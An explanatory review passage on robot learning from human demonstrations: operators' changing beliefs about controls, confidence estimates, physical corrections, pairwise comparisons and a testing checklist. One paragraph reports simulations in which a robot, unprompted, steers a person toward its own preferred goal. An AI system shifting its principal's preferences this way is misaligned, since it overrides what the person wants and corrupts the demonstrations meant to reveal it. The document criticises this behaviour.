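An operator's beliefs about the controls can also change during a recording. Suppose she wants the left cup, presses left once, sees the gripper go right, and then presses right twice. With the fixed 90% estimate, the learner assigns the left cup a probability of 32%. If it instead assumes that one press is enough for her to discover the mirroring, the probability is 94%. In the ice-cream recordings, some of the movements away from the target that annotators labelled as mistakes may have had this cause.

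The operator's learning can even reveal a goal that would otherwise stay hidden. If the learner starts with no idea whether she expects ordinary or mirrored controls, and again assumes that one press teaches her the mapping, the same three presses raise the probability of the left cup to 88%. If it had assumed that her beliefs were fixed, the probability would have stayed at 50%. This result depends on how fast the learner assumes she learns. If she actually needs ten presses to notice the mirroring, the learner will misread the second and third.

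Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, estimate how people learn from recordings instead of choosing a rule in advance. If $\theta_t$ is what the person believes at step $t$, then

$$\theta_{t+1}=f(\theta_0,\;x_{0:t+1},\;u_{0:t}),$$

where $x_{0:t+1}$ is everything that has happened so far, including the result of the latest input, and $u_{0:t}$ is the list of the person's inputs. The function $f$ is a neural network. Tian and colleagues train it on recordings of people getting used to a robot, by searching for the pattern of learning that makes each input as sensible as possible given the person's belief at that moment.

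Finding the best input would normally require solving a new planning problem for every change in belief. Tian and colleagues avoid this by approximating the robot's movement with linear equations and the reward with a quadratic one, so a formula gives the best input for any belief. They tested the method on simulated people with known beliefs. Some adjusted their beliefs a little after every movement, and others only after a large enough surprise. As the network got better at predicting the simulated people's actions, it also got better at estimating their beliefs.

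### An arm that teaches its own dynamics

Tian and colleagues used their model of how people learn to make a robot arm teach people how it moves. The arm follows an equal mix of the person's input and its own. It chooses its input to bring the person's belief about how it moves closer to the truth while changing their input as little as possible.

Participants controlled a seven-jointed Jaco arm by pointing an index finger at a webcam, and tried to move the gripper to four places arranged in a diamond on a table. They first practised with the ordinary arm. Software then simulated two unfamiliar robots by biasing the arm's movements along one axis of the table or the other.

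The researchers fitted the model of learning to recordings from twelve people and ran the test with ten others. Each of the ten used one of the unfamiliar robots with teaching and the other without, in varying order, and gave three demonstrations of about a minute on each robot. The researchers couldn't observe what people believed, so they measured how far each input was from the best input for the real arm.

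The arm taught by exaggerating its bias at the start. This may work because people ignore a small drift but notice a large one, like the simulated learners who responded only to big surprises. People's inputs were closer to the best ones with teaching than without ($p=0.001$). There was weaker evidence that this advantage changed between the first and second half of the interaction ($p=0.098$), so the study gives stronger evidence for better inputs with the teaching arm than for faster learning. Tian and colleagues don't report a final test in which people used the biased arm without its help. Participants noticed no significant improvement in their performance or in their understanding of the arm.

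A laboratory could use such an arm during practice, but the recordings would make poor demonstrations because the arm produces half of each movement. A policy trained on them might copy the exaggerated bias.

In other simulations, Tian and colleagues applied the same method to people's goals. One simulated person wanted to put an object in a tray that was too full, and another wanted to move straight to a cup although grasps from that direction tended to fail. The robot knew the better option and aimed to complete the task with little intervention. Nobody had told it to change what the person wanted, but it pushed harder early on because this would lead the person to adopt its choice. That may help if the person hasn't noticed that the tray is full. But it's a serious problem for a robot that is supposed to learn what the person wants, because the person's later demonstrations may show a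 goal that came from the robot.

### Newer methods

Schwarzer and colleagues' network, which learns to predict rewards from behaviour in known tasks, can handle reversed movements without a separate model of the operator's beliefs. In one set of simulated tasks, the robot arm reached for a point on the opposite side from its real goal, and the network could still infer the goal because the reversal was always the same. However, the network needs a lot of data. In a harder version, in which the arm circled around a wrong position, policies trained on the inferred rewards covered 81% of the distance to the goal when the network had trained on 80 known tasks, and 93% when it had trained on 1,280. At the paper's usual 100 demonstrations per task, even 80 tasks would require 8,000 demonstrations. The network would also infer the wrong goal if an operator learned the controls and stopped reversing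 her movements.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a learner that allows for a change in the demonstrator. People first give demonstrations without guidance, then give more after the robot has drawn their attention to parts of the task that the first set left unclear. The learner uses a different $\beta$ for each set but assumes that both follow the same reward. A laboratory could treat early and late sessions in a similar way. This would make an early misunderstanding count for less but wouldn't correct its direction, so the first presses with mirrored controls would still be weak evidence for the wrong cup.

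*Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (2026), a simulation study, instead models how strongly an operator experiences a device as part of her own body. In the model, this feeling changes from second to second and depends on the device's settings, such as feedback strength. That dependence is built into the simulation, so the study isn't evidence about real operators. Still, an earlier estimate of an operator's beliefs could plausibly become outdated when the settings change, so it's sensible to repeat the known-goal trials whenever the control mapping changes.

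Some methods for inferring goals don't model what the operator believes. Bowman and Zhang (2025), in *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm*, analyse 600 hand movements by 25 people operating a robot without a handheld controller. Their software treats an unusually sudden jump in the movement as a sign that the person has chosen a new goal. But a newcomer who sees the gripper going the wrong way may reverse her hand just as suddenly while still reaching for the same object. Software can't easily distinguish this correction from a change of goal without an estimate of what she expected the robot to do.

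### Testing beliefs without changing them

Known-goal trials can change the operator's belief about the controls, which they are supposed to measure. An operator who presses left to reach the left cup and sees the gripper move right may have learned the mapping by the end of the trial. Gopinath and colleagues' picture test avoids this if the robot doesn't move and nobody tells the operator whether she chose correctly.

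A laboratory could ask the operator a few such questions before and after each block of recordings, with goals in several directions. If her answers are the same, a single estimate of her beliefs is probably adequate for that block. If they differ, the learner could use the earlier answers for the first recordings and the later answers for the last ones, and allow for either belief in the recordings in between. Nobody has tested this procedure on robot demonstrations. She may also react differently when the arm is moving than when she has time to think, so the laboratory should follow the questions with a few real movements toward known goals.

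## Checking that the robot inferred the right goal

A laboratory can correct for what an operator was able to show and for what she expected the controls to do, but both corrections rest on estimates that may be wrong. To check the inferred goal, the laboratory needs situations in which a preference and a difficulty with the controls lead to different behaviour. For example, an operator using a spacemouse may move a mug high above the rim of a box. If she wants the mug to pass that high, she'll also carry it high when she guides the arm by hand, and she'll choose the high path over a lower one after watching the robot perform both. If the spacemouse caused the high path, she'll probably do neither.

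An easier check needs only the recordings. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues have the learner estimate how well any goal it can represent explains what the person did.

### Estimating confidence along with the goal

Their learner describes a motion $\xi$ by a list of features $\Phi(\xi)$, each of which measures a cost, such as how close a cup comes to a laptop. The weights $\theta$ express how much the person cares about each one. Designers usually fix $\beta$, the number for how reliably she picks the best option. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights:

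$$P(\xi\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{\exp(-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'\in\Xi}\exp(-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(\xi'))},\qquad b'(\theta,\beta)\propto P(\xi\mid\theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta).$$

Here $b$ is the learner's belief before the recording and $b'$ is its belief afterwards. The vector $\theta$ always has length 1, because otherwise doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ would give the same predictions, and the size of $\beta$ would be meaningless.

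When $\beta$ is 0, every motion is equally likely whatever the weights are, so a recording can't change the learner's belief about them. The learner therefore learns less from a recording that none of its goals explains well.

Suppose the robot considers two goals, keeping a cup away from a laptop and keeping the cup close to the table. There are three possible routes, $\beta$ is either 0 or 5, and every combination of goal and $\beta$ starts out equally likely. The costs are made up for illustration.

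| Route the operator shows | Laptop cost | Table cost | Probability of "laptop" if $\beta$ is fixed at 5 | Probability of "laptop" if the learner estimates $\beta$ | Probability that $\beta$ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the laptop | 0 | 1 | 99% | 80% | 40% |
| Low, past the laptop | 1 | 0 | 1% | 20% | 40% |
| High, over the laptop | 1 | 1.5 | 92% | 50% | 99% |

The high route is a poor choice for either goal. With a fixed $\beta$, the learner still assigns 92% probability to "laptop", only because the route is slightly worse for the other goal. When it estimates $\beta$, it remains uncertain. Estimating $\beta$ also slows learning from a clear demonstration, as the first row shows.

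### Twelve people carrying coffee

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people practised guiding the arm by hand, then used it to carry a cup of coffee from a shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The learner had three features: the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table and its closeness to the laptop. To limit computation, the learner compared each recording with 1,500 computed motions and considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 100.

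When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 recordings gave high confidence in the right weights. Two people had passed too close to the laptop. From all 12 recordings together, the learner still found the right weights, but the most probable $\beta$ was about 1, compared with 100 for one good recording.

In a second case, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, but the learner had no feature for this. Its confidence in every set of weights was low, and combining the 12 recordings lowered it further.

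The method did less well when people demonstrated from a different position beside the arm. They again kept the cup away from their bodies, but some of their routes also avoided the laptop. From one such recording, the learner inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a short route past the laptop. Their recordings were ambiguous and kept the learner's overall confidence low, although its estimate still slightly favored the laptop.

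In the last case, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The learner's feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole motion, so the ideal motion lowered the cup to table height immediately and then moved it across. Most people lowered it gradually. A single recording was too ambiguous to identify the goal, but all 12 together were enough.

### Why low confidence doesn't identify the problem

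The operator in the table may have taken the high route because she was sitting nearby and wanted the coffee away from her lap, a goal the learner can't represent. Or she may have tried to go around the laptop and pushed the controls the wrong way. Both explanations produce the same recording, and so the same estimate of $\beta$. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people behave. The case of the table adds another explanation, that the learner has the right concept but defines it differently from the person.

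An operator who struggles with the controls needs practice, while a learner without the right concept needs a new feature. Trials with a known goal help to decide which remedy to use. If the operator goes neatly around the laptop when asked to, the controls are less likely to be the cause of the high route.

High confidence can also be misleading. In the first section's example, an operator wants to move a mug quickly, but the spacemouse makes her carry it high over a box. Suppose $\beta$ is either 0 or 1, with equal prior probability. After ten such recordings, the learner assigns a probability above 99% to her wanting clearance, and also to $\beta$ being 1, because a preference for clearance explains the detour very well. Although the method can detect erratic behaviour, it misses a consistent detour that matches one of its features.

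*Robots That Know What to Ask* uses a different sign of trouble, a feature that varies widely across one person's demonstrations. The person may not care about the feature, or may have been too busy with something else to control it, so the robot names it when asking for more demonstrations. In a user study, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after no guidance or after only watching the robot. But a detour that the device forces on every attempt hardly varies, so this method would treat it as a well-demonstrated preference.

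### Corrections by pushing the arm

A laboratory can also let the robot act on the inferred reward and have the operator push the arm when it does something wrong. She needs no controller, but her push may change more than she intends. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments on this problem, including one that Bajcsy and colleagues first published in 2018.

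After a push, their learner updates its estimate of the reward weights by

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta+\alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big),$$

where $\xi_r$ is the robot's planned path, $\xi_h$ is the path that the push implies, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. In this formula, a higher weight means that the person wants more of the feature. Suppose someone pushes a cup down toward the table and accidentally tilts it. The push raises the feature for closeness to the table by 0.4 and lowers the feature for uprightness by 0.2. With $\alpha$ at 1, the learner adds 0.4 to the first weight but also takes 0.2 from the second, as if she wanted a tilted cup. A "one-at-a-time" rule avoids this by updating only the feature that changed most.

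Twelve people who had never used the arm tried both rules. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high above the table. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers showed everyone the desired motion, so they knew the right weights.

With the one-at-a-time rule, people's pushes moved the weights in the wrong direction less often in both tasks ($p<0.0001$ for each weight). The final weights were also closer to the right ones when both height and angle needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, the robot preserved the angle weight better but learned the height weight less well ($p<0.001$), possibly because the rule discards a correct change in height whenever the push tilts the cup more than it lowers it.

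The rule had no detectable effect on how long or how hard people pushed. Participants felt they had to undo fewer mistakes with it, but they knew which rule the robot was using, so their expectations may have affected their ratings.

In a simulation, the person tended to pull the cup toward her body while trying to lower it. She had to correct the robot in an average of 3.56 time steps when the learner updated one feature at a time, compared with 5.24 when it updated every feature. But a stronger bias could make the one-at-a-time rule fail. If someone makes corrections through a joystick that always tilts the cup more than it moves it, the learner will update only the tilt.

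Bobu and colleagues also apply their confidence estimate to pushes. They compare each push with the smallest one that would have changed the features by the same amount, and the learner gives the push less weight if the person used much more force than necessary. In a study with 12 people, this brought the robot closer to the desired motion than a fixed $\beta$ when people corrected something the learner had no feature for ($p=0.001$). When the learner had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. But a clumsy push toward a goal the learner can represent also wastes force, so low confidence is as ambiguous for pushes as for demonstrations.

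### Choosing between two motions

An operator can judge a motion without being able to produce it. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) uses demonstrations to form a rough estimate of the reward. The robot then shows the operator pairs of motions and asks which one she prefers. Each answer is a choice between the two motions shown, so nobody has to guess what else she could have done.

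Palan and colleagues had fifteen people, six of whom had robotics experience, steer a seven-jointed arm with a keyboard. The robot had to learn to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers because a simulated person reached similar accuracy with both. They then changed the scene and had each participant watch the robot act on the two learned rewards.

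Participants tended to say that the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and to prefer training it that way ($p=0.02$ for both). Many had struggled with the keyboard. "I had a hard time controlling the robot," one wrote, and another said that giving demonstrations was difficult for someone who isn't "kinetically gifted".

With demonstrations alone, the robot often didn't try to reach the goal. The learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one of the test scenes the block was closer to the robot, so staying away scored better than reaching. Palan and colleagues compare this to overfitting, because the learned reward suited only the original scene. The keyboard may also have contributed, if people steered far around the block because they didn't trust their control of the arm. The study can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows the value of testing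 an inferred reward in a changed scene.

Comparisons were not clearly easier for participants ($p=0.297$). The software took about 45 seconds to generate each pair, or about 11 minutes for all 15, and one participant found it hard to tell what the comparisons were about.

More demonstrations can also make comparisons less efficient. In simulations of the same reaching task, learning was slower when it started from three demonstrations than from one. Palan and colleagues think the demonstrations were poor and made the learner too sure of the wrong weights. Even so, a proof in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) supports collecting demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards as the most efficient order.

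In the mug example, three recordings of the high path make the odds about 400 to 1 in favor of "clearance". If the operator then chooses the direct path over the high one, and $\beta$ is still 1, her answer divides the odds by $e^2$. Three such answers bring the odds back to even, and another three make them about 400 to 1 in favor of "speed". However, Palan and colleagues' software selects pairs whose answer it can't predict. Once it assigns a high probability to "clearance" because of the detours, it's unlikely to test clearance again. A laboratory should therefore add a few fixed comparisons for anything the device may have distorted.

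*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Mehta and Losey, presents a method that learns from all three kinds of feedback without a list of features chosen in advance, which makes a missing concept less likely. But Bobu and colleagues point out that a more flexible learner can nearly always find some goal that fits the data, so it takes more varied data to reveal a mistake.

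### The same goals through two interfaces

Researchers could measure how much of an inferred goal comes from the interface by giving the same people the same goals on two interfaces, before and after practice. The mug task would suit this, with hand guidance and a spacemouse as the two interfaces. One instruction would be to put the mug in the box as quickly as possible, and the other would be to keep it well above the rim.

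The participants should be new to both interfaces, and half should start with each. On each interface, everyone would record five demonstrations for each goal, practise until they reached a set success rate, and then record five more for each goal, making 40 recordings per person. The learner would fit a separate reward to each set of five, using the same features and treatment of $\beta$ throughout. Trainers could give advice about the device but not about the path.

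Let $\hat w_{d,t}$ be the weight on clearance that the learner infers from interface $d$ at time $t$ when people try to be quick. The gap between the interfaces is

$$G_t=\hat w_{\text{spacemouse},t}-\hat w_{\text{hand},t}.$$

Suppose the inferred weight on clearance is 0.8 with the spacemouse and 0.1 with hand guidance before practice, and 0.3 and 0.1 afterwards. The gap between the interfaces falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The part that disappeared probably came from inexperience, while the rest came from the device or from difficulties that needed more practice. If both interfaces gave the same wrong weight, the researchers should suspect the features, the model of behaviour or the instruction. The second goal is a control, because the weight should be high on both interfaces when people do want clearance.

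Hand guidance introduces its own distortions, so this design treats the instructed goal, rather than the hand-guided result, as the correct answer. Detecting an average change of 0.3 in the gap with 80% probability takes about 24 participants if the change has a standard deviation of 0.5 between people.

No published study appears to have run this test. In the closest study, *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (2021), seven people gave demonstrations both by hand guidance and with a joystick. The researchers used the recordings to learn new control mappings, then tested how well a simulated person could steer a robot arm with those mappings. They did not compare inferred rewards.

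*DexDirect* (2026) has a good design for comparing interfaces. Ten newcomers used three interfaces in rotating order, with the same arm, robot hand and visual feedback, and had a minute to practise each task. But the study measured task success, not what a learner would infer about people's goals. Li and colleagues measured practice time, workload, preference and policy success, and Vanc and colleagues measured whether replays worked, how long demonstrations took and what went wrong. *PAKT* (2026) compares interfaces using one trained operator and calls for a study in which many users try the interfaces in a balanced order.

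Some of these researchers already have recordings of the same people doing the same tasks through several interfaces. Fitting rewards to those recordings would give a first estimate of the gap, but it wouldn't show how the gap changes with practice.

### A checklist

The costs below are rough, and the cheapest tests come first.

| Test | Cost | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate $\beta$ along with the reward | Computing time only | No available goal explains the recordings well |
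| Run the inferred reward in a changed scene | A few robot trials | Too much weight on one feature, such as avoiding an obstacle |
| Known-goal trials | A few minutes per operator, repeated as she learns | Wrong beliefs about the controls |
| Ask about features that vary widely | One question and a few more demonstrations | The operator cared about something but didn't show it consistently |
| Let the operator push the arm | A few supervised robot trials | Visible mistakes in the robot's behaviour |
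| Compare pairs of motions, including fixed pairs | About 11 minutes of waiting for 15 pairs in Palan and colleagues' system | A detour or other difficulty that the learner took for a preference |
| Use two interfaces, before and after practice | A second device, practice on both and about 40 recordings per person | Goals that change with the interface or with experience |
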